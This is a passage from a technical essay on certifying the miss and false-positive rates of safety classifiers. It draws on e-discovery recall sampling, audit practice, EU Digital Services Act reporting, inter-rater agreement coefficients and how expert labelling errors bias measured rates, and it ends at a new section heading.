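The usual check is an elusion test, in which lawyers read a random sample of the discard pile, their equivalent of the unflagged pool. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and it can be low even when recall is poor. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Elusion is 3%, but the search has found 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents, a recall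 of 25%.

Suppose the lawyers in this example read 100 documents from each pile and estimate recall from the two results. On average they will get 31%, which is too high. About one time in twenty, none of the 100 discarded documents will be relevant, and the estimate will be 100%. Smaller samples make this more likely, and with only 20 discarded documents it would happen more than half the time. Webber notes that this creates a perverse incentive for people who evaluate their own searches, because they can improve their apparent results by checking fewer documents.

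Reporting a bound removes this incentive. If reviewers find nothing relevant in a sample of 100 discarded documents, the discarded pile could still contain about 3,000 relevant ones. Even with 1,000 relevant documents known to be in the retrieved pile, recall could then be as low as about 25%.

Webber compared several intervals for recall and found that the normal approximation then in use was often too narrow. His preferred method starts from a weak prior assumption and uses the sample from each pile to calculate the probability of each possible number of relevant documents in that pile. A computer then uses these probabilities to draw many pairs of numbers, one for each pile, and works out the recall for each pair. The middle 95% of those recall values form the interval. In his simulations the interval contained the true recall about as often as it should on average, which suits reporting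 an estimate better than certifying a limit.

Many lawyers repeat the elusion test until a sample of the discard pile contains no relevant documents. After each failed test, they use the sample to retrain the classifier, continue the review and later draw a new sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that this undermines the stated confidence, just as labelling more items after a failed test does. If the pile did not improve over ten rounds and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 40%.

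A similar bias appears when lawyers use a single sample to track progress throughout the review. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant, and the lawyers want to find half of them. They pick ten at random beforehand and stop once the review has reached five of those ten. On average they will have found only about 45% of the documents.

The valid rule that Lewis and colleagues propose also starts with a random sample of relevant documents, but the review must find more of them before it stops. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, it must find 14 of 14 sampled documents, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. The lawyers choose the sample size in advance, which determines how many sampled documents the review must find before stopping.

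The smallest sample rarely leads to the cheapest review. If the review must continue until every sampled document is found, one that is unusually hard to find can prolong it long after recall has passed 80%. In simulated reviews for one topic, the most expensive of 100 runs cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. Lewis and colleagues also warn that a single coding error can have large consequences under this rule. If one of the 14 documents is actually irrelevant, reviewers may have to read most of the collection to reach it.

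The developer of a safety classifier can use the same mathematics to choose a threshold. The developer takes 149 hazardous items that played no part in building the classifier and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. With 95% confidence, the classifier will then miss at most 2% of similar items. This method sets a threshold rather than passing or failing the classifier, so a good classifier can't fail, but one odd or mislabelled item can lower the threshold enough to cause many false positives. Using about 970 items and setting the threshold at the thirteenth-lowest score gives the same guarantee with much less dependence on any one item. The developer would still have to measure the false-positive rate on separate benign items.

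### "Plus or minus 5% at 95% confidence"

In legal review, people often describe a sample as having "a margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level". According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021), a polemic against the industry's sales claims, this means a random sample of 385 documents. A margin of ±2% requires about 2,400. Recall is estimated only from the relevant documents in the sample, so its margin is much wider. If 10% of documents are relevant, a sample of 385 contains about 38 of them, and an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of roughly ±13 points.

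Grossman and Cormack also object to measuring the software alone. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the classifier catches 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the ones it catches, overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Likewise, a miss rate measured only on the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*'s two-stage filter would leave out every hazardous document that the keyword list never passed on.

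Their third objection is to reviewers who know, or can guess, how someone has already coded a document. They compare these reviewers to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. They argue that nobody can put any limit on the error with such reviewers. A developer who shows experts the classifier's verdict alongside each test item takes the same risk.

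They conclude that samples of this size can expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success, and that courts should rely on methods that researchers have already tested under controlled conditions. This is reasonable for a single lawsuit, where a large validation sample may cost more than it is worth. It is less persuasive for a safety classifier that screens millions of prompts, because the developer can spread the cost of a large test over all of them.

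### What carries over, and where the examiner is the weak point

The chemistry classifier's developer could apply audit practice directly. Before testing, the developer would write down the 2% tolerable miss rate, the 5% risk of a false claim, an expected miss rate of 1%, and the resulting plan to test about 970 hazardous items and allow no more than 12 misses. The developer would then publish the upper bound on the miss rate whatever the result.

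The specific deviation rates that auditors tolerate do not carry over to safety classifiers. A payment on an unstamped invoice may still be proper, so a 5% deviation rate does not mean that 5% of the money is misstated. Auditors also combine the test with other evidence and can examine transactions directly if a control fails. A missed hazardous prompt is itself the failure the developer is trying to prevent, and there may be no later check to catch it.

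The larger difference is that an auditor can usually tell whether a stamp or signature is missing by looking at the document, while a chemist often cannot tell whether a text is hazardous.

Audit guidance treats examiners' errors separately from sampling risk, and the sample-size tables make no allowance for them. The AICPA defines sampling risk as the possibility that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the same test would have produced if applied to every item. An auditor who misreads a document would misread it in a full examination too, so the mistake falls outside that definition. Auditors call the risk of such mistakes non-sampling risk. A larger sample does not reduce it. Audit firms control it with training, supervision and review of the finished work.

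That division is sensible when examiner errors are far rarer than the deviations the auditor is counting. Examiner errors may be more common on specialist text. Grossman and Cormack estimate that an expert who reviewed a whole collection would achieve only about 65% recall and precision when judged against a second expert.

Supervision also fails when everyone makes the same mistake. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a confidence interval covers only sampling variation. If a platform's classifier, appeal reviewers and auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the audit will show good results and the interval will not widen to reflect the error.

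Auditors count an item they cannot examine as a deviation. A developer could likewise count as a miss any item that the classifier passed and the experts could not settle. If there were five of these among 500 test items and no other misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would rise from 0.6% to 2.1%. The result would be cautious and would show readers how much of the claim depends on disputed items. However, the rule does not correct for items on which the experts are confident but wrong.

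*Thinking Like a Botanist* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind audit of expert labels in a plant-disease dataset of 24,950 images. The audit found one critical error in 500 items, a rate of 0.2%. The AICPA table gives an upper limit of 1.0% for that result. If the audited items were a random sample of the images, the whole dataset could contain nearly 250 critical errors, while the measured rate suggests about 50.

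This limit assumes that the auditors recognised every critical error they saw. If they recognised only half, the limit would be about 1.9%. The dataset's experts agreed 99.3% of the time on whether a disease label was correct and 93.8% of the time on visual symptoms, so they disagreed more often than the audit found critical errors. The audit is good evidence that serious labelling errors are uncommon, but it cannot support a claim as precise as 0.2%.

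*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatically labelled product data, estimates that 97.9% of its labels are correct, with a 95% interval from 96.7% to 99.0%. The calculation assumes that the one expert who settled disagreements was always right, and the study calls this assumption the protocol's principal limitation.

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, reviewers rechecked 90 labels without seeing the original verdicts and changed two. The estimated error rate, weighted by category, was 0.85%. The paper does not treat this estimate as an upper bound and notes that it leaves out errors in human judgement. This caution is justified. The reviewers found no errors among 40 tasks labelled as free of inconsistencies, but in the AICPA table a sample of 40 with no errors still has an upper limit of 7.3%.

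### Reported error rates under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms that moderate content automatically, including text, to publish indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes the EU's standard reporting template, which asks for accuracy, precision and recall, and finds that platforms still report in different ways. For example, YouTube put its figures for users' content and for advertisements in separate files.

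Before there was a template, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) criticised the law's wording because the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when violations are rare, and because the Act does not specify what counts as the correct answer or which data the platform should test on. Asking for precision and recall deals with the first problem, but does not show who labelled the test items or how well they did it.

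The Act also requires an independent audit at least once a year. According to Holistic AI, an AI governance company, the detailed audit rules require auditors to assess whether the information that platforms must publish is free from material error or omission. The rules, as reproduced by EURLexa, define audit risk broadly as the risk of an incorrect opinion or conclusion. In principle, then, an auditor should be able to challenge a reported error rate, including the labels behind it.

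DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts 19 providers that published audit reports at the end of 2024. All the companies except Wikipedia received "negative" overall results, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments*. Those results cover many duties besides error reporting, so they are not evidence that the published rates were wrong. It is unclear whether any auditor relabelled a random sample of moderation decisions to test a published rate. For other algorithmic duties, such as the limits on targeted advertising, several audits used inconsistent methods and had little technical depth.

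Even a thorough auditor would lack a tolerable error rate to test against. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Act makes platforms disclose the accuracy they achieved but never requires them to declare a target beforehand. They propose a check that would work if platforms declared one. Suppose a platform declares that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If the appeal reviewers applied the same standard to the same evidence, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. Even if some reversals were mistaken, the platform would still have missed its target unless more than 36% of them were.

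The check does not require a random sample or an appeal from every affected user, because uncontested wrong removals can only make the true rate higher. For the same reason, it can refute a claim but cannot confirm one. Confirmed user reports of harmful posts that the platform left up provide a similar minimum for misses.

A developer of safety classifiers could use the first half of this method by counting the chemists and nurses who successfully complain about being wrongly blocked. The second half would be much weaker, because someone who gets a hazardous answer past the classifier has no reason to report it. Paid testers and investigators uncover some of these misses, but the developer has to look for the rest with expert-labelled items.

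## What agreement coefficients measure, and what they leave out

Nobody can look up whether an expert's label is right, so developers often have two experts label the same items and report how far they agree. Many report this as Cohen's kappa, a coefficient Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. Poor agreement is a useful warning, but kappa and other agreement coefficients are not error rates, and converting between the two requires assumptions that often fail for specialist text.

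### Five coefficients from one table

Suppose two chemists, working separately, label the same 100 items.

| | Chemist B: hazardous | Chemist B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist A: hazardous | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Chemist A: benign | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Raw agreement, Po, is the share of items that both raters label the same way, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Much of this agreement would occur whatever the raters' skill, because both call most items benign. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that two raters who each call 15% of items positive must agree on at least 70% of all items, even if they disagree as often as possible.

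Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Pe is the agreement that would result if each chemist kept the same share of hazardous labels but assigned them at random. Here it is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so kappa is 0.155 / 0.255, or 0.61. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and random labelling gives 0 on average.

Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. It compares the observed disagreement, Do, with the disagreement De expected if someone pooled all 200 labels and paired them at random:

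α = 1 − Do / De.

The pool contains 30 hazardous and 170 benign labels, so De is 2 × 30 × 170 / (200 × 199), or 0.256. With Do at 0.10, alpha is 0.61. Alpha stays close to kappa unless the sample is small or the two raters use the labels at very different rates. It also works with more than two raters and with missing labels.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of hazardous labels. For the table, this term is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255), or 0.87.

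The overlap index, also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of items that both chemists call hazardous by the number that at least one calls hazardous, which gives 10 / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.50. It leaves out the items that both call benign.

The same 100 pairs of labels produce values from 0.50 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The documentation for one package in the statistical language R shows how to compute seven coefficients from a single table. A developer who chooses among them after seeing the results can pick the one with the highest value, so the test plan should specify which one to use.

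### The same experts at two prevalences

Suppose two experts each have a label sensitivity of 0.95, meaning that they recognise 95% of truly hazardous items, and a label specificity of 0.98, meaning that they correctly label 98% of truly benign ones. Suppose also that they err independently. If the true prevalence is π, each of them labels a share p = 0.95π + 0.02(1 − π) of all items hazardous. Both give that label to a share 0.95²π + 0.02²(1 − π). Putting these into the definition of kappa gives

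κ = π(1 − π)(0.95 + 0.98 − 1)² / (p(1 − p)).

The next table applies this to a test set that is half hazardous and to one with the 1% prevalence of the running example.

| | Half hazardous | 1% hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Items each expert labels hazardous | 48.5% | 2.9% |
| Raw agreement | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Kappa | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Overlap index | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Chance that one expert's hazardous label is right | 98% | 32% |

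The experts are exactly as skilled in both columns. Kappa would be 0.78 at 10% prevalence and only 0.04 at 0.1%.

Kappa falls when hazards are rare, for the same reason that a classifier's precision does. At 1% prevalence, each expert labels about two benign items hazardous for every real hazard they recognise, and the other expert usually labels those two items benign.

This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) objects that critics of kappa's dependence on prevalence rely on one highly specific model of how diagnosticians decide. A chemist who expects half the items to be hazardous may call a doubtful one hazardous more readily than a chemist reading ordinary traffic. A balanced test set may also contain easier items than ordinary traffic. The fall from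 0.87 to 0.30 could therefore be larger or smaller for a real pair of experts.

### The kappa paradox and the dispute over AC1

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. One is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other, as in the 1% column above. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) restates both paradoxes and compares how several coefficients behave in each.

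Kappa can also rise when raters differ more in how often they use each label, even if they agree on the same number of items. Suppose two chemists agree on 60 of 100 items. If one calls 60 items hazardous and the other 70, kappa is 0.13. If the second chemist instead calls 30 hazardous, kappa rises to 0.26, although the chemists now seem to be applying different standards. Kappa rises because the agreement expected by chance falls from 0.54 to 0.46, while the observed agreement stays at 0.60.

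Gwet introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). He assumed that raters are certain about some items and guess on others with 50/50 odds. When at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which this happens. That share can't be observed, so Gwet approximated it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels are equally common and approaches 0 as one label becomes more dominant. AC1's chance term is half of this value, so it can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes.

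Kappa's chance-agreement term can approach 1, which Gwet considers a mistake. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study of personality-disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same pair of raters. It argues for AC1 on the grounds that it is closer to the raw agreement and that clinicians need confidence in their measures.

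But closeness to raw agreement is a weak reason to use AC1 when raw agreement is misleading. Vach and Gerke show that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters disagree when each calls a proportion p of items positive, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. At a fixed raw agreement, AC1 rises as one label becomes rarer, even though agreement is then easier to achieve. In their example, two raters each call 90% of items positive and disagree on 20%, the maximum possible. Vach and Gerke calculate an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

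At 1% prevalence, a high AC1 is very weak evidence of skill. The two experts in the previous table reach 0.96. Two people who each labelled the same share of items hazardous as the experts did, but without reading any of them, would reach 0.94, although their kappa would be 0.

For a safety classifier's test set, Vach and Gerke have the better argument. The rare label is the one that matters, and a kappa of 0.30 correctly indicates that a hazardous label from one expert is unreliable at that prevalence. Gwet's side is right on the narrower point that a low kappa doesn't prove the experts lack skill. A developer who compares kappas from test sets with different prevalences may replace a good pair of experts with a worse one.

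Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, which was the most stable of those they compared. B is calculated by squaring the number of agreements on each label, adding the squares, and dividing by the sum of the products of each label's row and column totals. But Vach and Gerke's two raters, who agree as little as possible, would still get a B of 0.78, so the objection to AC1 also applies to B.

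Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed the simpler remedy of reporting agreement separately for each label. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also recommends this, because it is more informative for clinicians than kappa. Agreement on the hazardous label is twice the number of items that both raters call hazardous, divided by the total number of hazardous labels the two raters gave. In the chemists' table this is 20 / 30, or 67%, compared with 94% for the benign label. For the two experts at 1% prevalence, the figures are 32% for hazardous and 98% for benign. Publishing the four counts in the table is better still, since readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

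### From agreement to label accuracy

In *KappaAcc*, Bakeman (2022) argues that researchers should ask whether observers are accurate enough instead of whether kappa is big enough. His program finds how accurate two simulated observers would have to be to produce the real observers' kappa. It assumes that both observers have the same accuracy on every category and label independently.

With two labels, the same assumptions give a simple formula for raw agreement. If each expert mislabels a share e of the items, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The share of disagreements, D, is then

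D = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

For the chemists, D is 0.10 and e is 5.3%. (The equation has a second solution, 94.7%, for experts who are nearly always wrong.) As a rule of thumb, each expert's error rate is about half the disagreement rate.

Under the same assumptions, both experts are wrong on only e², or 0.28%, of the items. If the developer kept only the 90 items on which they agreed, about 0.3% of the labels would be wrong. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, but the figure depends almost entirely on the assumptions, so it is weak support for discarding disputed items and treating the rest as settled.

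We cannot use the chemists' table to check the assumption that experts are equally accurate on hazardous and benign items. Each of the following pairs of experts, erring independently, would be expected to produce exactly that table.

| | True prevalence | Label sensitivity | Label specificity | Wrong labels per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both kinds of item | 10.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
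| Never call a benign item hazardous | 22.5% | 66.7% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Never miss a hazardous item | 9.7% | 100% | 94.1% | 5.3% |

The experts in the second row miss a third of all hazards, while those in the third row miss none. A developer who sees only the agreement table cannot tell which pair did the labelling. Double-labelling more items would not help, because a two-by-two table gives only three independent numbers and there are five unknowns, namely prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each expert's labels.

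The table also doesn't show whether the experts are equally skilled. An expert who is always right and one who is wrong on 10% of the items also agree on 90% of them. If the second expert labels the rest of the test set alone, about 10% of those labels will be wrong, nearly double the 5.3% the formula gives.

### When both experts make the same mistake

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for specialist text. Two chemists may have learned from the same textbooks and usually apply the same written guideline, so they can make the same mistake, as a platform's reviewers and auditors can.

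Suppose a test set contains 500 hazardous and 500 benign items, and the guideline wrongly lists one group of precursors as harmless. In 100 of the hazardous items, the hazard depends on those precursors, and both chemists label these items benign. On the other 900 items, each chemist independently makes mistakes 1% of the time. They agree on 98.2% of the test set, and their kappa is 0.96. The formula would put each chemist's error rate at 0.9%, but the actual rate is 10.9%, and about a fifth of the hazardous items are labelled benign.

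Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, warn that errors in paired measurements may not be independent. Two experts' errors can be related even if the labelling guideline is sound. For example, if some hazards depend on one easily overlooked step in a procedure, a second chemist is more likely to miss a hazard that the first one missed.

If every item has a single right label, then whenever two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A disagreement rate of 10% therefore means that at least 5% of the labels, averaged over the two experts, are wrong. This holds even if the experts' errors are not independent or their skill is unequal, so low agreement can refute a claim that labels are accurate. The formula's 5.3% is only slightly above that minimum. The table gives no useful upper limit, because both experts may be wrong on any item where they agree,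 so high agreement cannot confirm that the labels are accurate.

Labelling separately prevents experts from copying each other, which is one source of shared error. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone and had two people judge a sample of the agents' actions without seeing each other's verdicts, the automated scores or the reference labels. But when reviewers had earlier checked the benchmark's own cases, they could see the initial label, so agreement in the blind exercise gives little evidence of how accurate those checks were. Blinding also does not remove errors that experts share because of similar training. A developer can only test for those by bringing in an expert from another institution or including items whose hazard is known from another source.

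### Where the customary thresholds come from

Researchers often describe agreement in words from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. A kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

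The statistician Joseph Fleiss set different thresholds in 1981, calling values from 0.60 to 0.75 "good" and anything higher "excellent". Bakeman objects that such definitions lack a convincing rationale and ignore the number of categories. The definitions also don't apply to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. The personality-disorder study used Landis and Koch's labels for both coefficients, so the same pair of raters had "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

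The threshold of 0.8 for alpha comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who advised content analysts to rely on data above that value and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. He also advised them to set the standard according to how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, which people who quote the number often omit. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta urged computational linguists to replace their several incompatible measures with the methods of content analysis, including kappa. That gave the field a common measure, but the thresholds were designed for research on texts in general, not for certifying an error rate.

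The next table shows how many labels can be wrong at two of Landis and Koch's boundaries. It uses the last formula's favourable assumptions that the experts are independent and equally accurate on hazardous and benign items.

| True prevalence in the test set | Wrong labels per expert at a kappa of 0.61 | At a kappa of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.9% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

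The number of categories also changes the result. In Bakeman's example, two observers who sorted behaviour into five categories had a kappa of 0.61. His program estimated that they were 82% accurate, so about 18% of their labels would be wrong.

On a balanced test set, then, "almost perfect" agreement can mean that 5% of labels are wrong, which is more than the 2% miss rate the developer of the chemistry classifier wants to certify. An alpha of 0.8 allows slightly more errors. The two experts would need a kappa of 0.98 to bring the share of wrong labels down to 0.5%. In the bottom row of the table, only 0.2% of all labels are wrong, but hazardous items are so rare that about 19% of the items an expert labels hazardous would be benign.

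*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that how much agreement is good enough depends on what the assessment is for. The developer of a safety classifier would have to start from the error rate to be certified, work out how many labels can be wrong before the claim fails, and then determine what evidence would show that the labels are that accurate. Even a high kappa does not provide this evidence unless the experts' errors are independent.

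### How uncertain a kappa is

Because double labelling is expensive, developers may calculate kappa from a small part of the test set. For the chemists' 100 items, the usual large-sample formula gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.83 around the kappa of 0.61. On Landis and Koch's scale, the chemists' agreement could be anything from "fair" to "almost perfect". With 10 disagreements in 100 items, the exact upper bound on the disagreement rate is 16.4%, so each chemist could be mislabelling 9% of the items even if their errors are independent.

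Tang and colleagues published intervals for their two judges, who sorted each phone action as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful.

| Sample | Items labelled by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative actions | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 | 0.685 to 0.866 |
| Borderline actions | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 | 0.570 to 0.910 |

The interval for the borderline actions runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. The two kappas are similar, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the judges found the borderline cases harder. Both judges worked in product operations and knew mobile apps well. Their task required less specialised knowledge than judging a synthesis route, so their agreement does not predict how closely chemists would agree. The width of the intervals is more informative, because a small sample of chemistry labels would leave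 similar uncertainty.

Tang and colleagues bootstrapped these intervals by resampling whole cases, which accounts for several actions coming from the same case. This method would have been useless if the judges had agreed on everything, just as a plain bootstrap is for a classifier with no errors.

Cantor (1996) complained in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa* that researchers rarely plan the size of agreement studies, and offered a method for two raters and two labels. When researchers do plan, they may test against a low level of agreement. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee prostheses, took its sample size of 59 from a published table, with a kappa of 0.50 as the value to rule out. On a balanced test set, two experts whose errors are independent would reach that kappa if each got nearly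 15% of their labels wrong.

Rare hazards make kappa harder to estimate. If the two experts with a true kappa of 0.30 double-labelled 1,000 random items at 1% prevalence, a typical interval for kappa would run from about 0.14 to 0.46. The interval is wide because the experts would agree on the hazardous label for only about nine items.

For a developer interested in label accuracy, the zero-error rule gives a clearer target than kappa. If two experts agree on all 40 items in a sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on their disagreement rate for such items is 7.2%. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each could still be mislabelling 3.7% of items. To show under the same assumptions, and at the same confidence level, that each mislabels at most 0.5%, they would have to label 300 items without disagreeing. At five minutes per item for each expert, this would take a total of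 50 hours.

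## How wrong labels distort a measured error rate

Wrong labels can cause a classifier's correct answers to be counted as errors, or hide mistakes that it shares with the experts. The size of the distortion depends on how accurate the labels are and how much of the test set is unsafe text.

### Apparent error rates when mistakes are independent

Suppose a classifier has a true miss rate m and false-positive rate f. The experts' labels have sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and a share π of the test items is truly hazardous. Suppose also the classifier is no more likely to err on an item the experts mislabel than on any other item of the same true class.

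The developer calculates the miss rate from all the items that the experts labelled hazardous. These include real hazards, which make up a share π·Se of the test set, and benign items that the experts mislabelled, a share (1 − π)(1 − Sp). The classifier passes a share m of the first group and 1 − f of the second, so the apparent miss rate is

m′ = [π·Se·m + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − f)] / [π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)].

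The same reasoning for the items labelled benign gives the apparent false-positive rate:

f′ = [(1 − π)·Sp·f + π(1 − Se)(1 − m)] / [(1 − π)·Sp + π(1 − Se)].

The next table applies these formulas to the chemistry classifier, for experts whose labels have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98.

| | True rate | Apparent rate, half hazardous | Apparent rate, 1% hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
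| Miss rate | 2% | 4.0% | 67.9% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 5.2% | 0.55% |
| Miss rate of a perfect classifier | 0% | 2.1% | 67.6% |
| False-positive rate of a perfect classifier | 0% | 4.9% | 0.05% |

At 1% prevalence, 100,000 items contain 1,000 hazards. The experts label 950 of these hazardous, along with 1,980 of the 99,000 benign items. The classifier misses 19 of the 950 and correctly passes 1,970 of the 1,980, so the test records 1,989 misses among the 2,930 items labelled hazardous. About 99% of those recorded misses are benign items that the experts mislabelled.

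On the balanced set, wrong labels distort the miss rate much less but greatly inflate the false-positive rate. Experts mislabel 5% of the set's many hazards as benign, and the classifier correctly flags nearly all of these, so each flag counts as a false alarm. Even a perfect classifier would fail to meet either of the developer's claims on this set.

Labels therefore have to be very accurate. To keep wrong labels from adding more than 0.2 percentage points to the apparent miss rate, experts can mislabel no more than about one benign item in 500 on the balanced set, or about one in 50,000 at 1% prevalence.

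In *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of search methods for lawsuits, Oard and Webber (2013) warn against relying on the two kinds of labelling mistake to cancel out, because the balance between them depends on prevalence. The experts in the example would label the right number of items hazardous only if about 29% of the items really were. Even then, the classifier would appear to miss 6.9% of hazards, because the items wrongly labelled hazardous are different from those wrongly labelled non-hazardous.

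A better remedy is to measure each error rate on items where wrong labels distort it least. According to *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), Greenberg and Jekel suggested in 1969 measuring a tuberculosis test's false positives in a population where the disease is rare and its false negatives in one where it is common. For the chemistry classifier, random traffic in which 1% of items are hazardous gives an apparent false-positive rate of 0.55%, close to the true 0.5%. A separate set in which 95% of items are hazardous gives an apparent miss rate of 2.1%. Questions that chemists write to be hazardous might reach that share, which is another reason to commission them instead of searching ordinary traffic.

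### Why more items do not help

A larger test narrows the interval around the apparent rate. On the balanced set, the chemistry classifier's interval narrows around 4.0%, and adding items will not move it towards 2%. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) makes the same point about medical studies: adding subjects "will do nothing to reduce bias".

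Oard and Webber express this as a formula for the average squared error of an estimated share:

mean squared error = sampling variance + bias².

Labelling more items reduces sampling error but not the bias from wrong labels. If the experts in the example label random items to estimate a prevalence that is truly 1%, their estimate will average 2.9%, a bias of 1.9 percentage points. With 10,000 items, the typical sampling error is 0.17 points, so further labelling would barely reduce the total error.

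When some labels are wrong, a larger test can make a good classifier less likely to pass. If the labels are correct, a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has about an 82% chance of passing the 970-item test, which allows 12 misses, and a 22% chance of passing the 149-item test. If the developer takes the test items from those that the experts labelled hazardous in a balanced set, the apparent miss rate is 3.0%, and the chance of passing falls to less than 0.1% on the larger test and about 1% on the smaller one.

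Labelling the unflagged pool has the same problem. To certify a 2% miss rate that way, the developer needed about 13,100 unflagged items with no hazards among them. Experts who mislabel 2% of benign items would mark about 262 of them hazardous, although only two or three really are.

### When the classifier repeats the experts' mistakes

Labelling mistakes make a good classifier look worse than it is when they are independent of the classifier's own mistakes, but better when the classifier makes the same ones. A developer can easily create shared mistakes by training the classifier on labels from the same experts who label the test set. A classifier that exactly reproduced the example experts' verdicts would score 0% on both error rates, although its true miss rate would be 5% and its true false-positive rate 2%.

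A classifier is more likely to copy the experts' labels in part than in full. Suppose a test set has 1,000 hazardous items, and the experts wrongly label 50 of them benign, all of which depend on one unfamiliar type of reaction. The classifier, trained on the same experts' earlier labels, passes all 50 and misses 19 of the other 950. The developer measures a miss rate of 19 in 950, or 2.0%, but the true rate is 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%.

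A low false-positive rate can indicate that the classifier misses the same hazards as the experts. If its mistakes had been independent of theirs, it would have flagged about 49 of the 50 hazards they overlooked, and the developer would have measured a false-positive rate of about 5.1%. The measured rate is instead 5 in 1,050, or 0.5%. At most 5 of the overlooked hazards can be among the flagged items, so the classifier must have passed at least 45 of them, and its true miss rate is at least 6.4%. A false-positive rate this low on a balanced set is suspicious if other evidence puts the experts' label sensitivity at 95%, but a developer who doesn't know the label sensitivity would probably take the low rate as good news.

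In legal review, one lawyer's view of what is relevant is often authoritative, but other people may label the documents used to train a classifier. In *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy* (2013), Webber and Pickens trained classifiers on other people's labels and evaluated them against the authoritative view. Training on these labels made the classifiers significantly worse at sorting documents into relevant and irrelevant, but harmed their ranking of documents less. A reader would have to go on average 25% further down the ranking to find the same number of relevant documents.

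This loss shows up only because the evaluation used the authoritative labels. If the people who labelled the training documents had also labelled the test documents, the classifier would have been judged against their idea of relevance. The result also suggests that a developer may be able to repair part of the loss without retraining, by choosing the threshold on a smaller set of better labels, since the ranking suffered less than the yes-or-no decisions. The 25% figure is unlikely to apply to chemical hazard, which is a different judgement from legal relevance.

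### How medical regulators handle an imperfect reference

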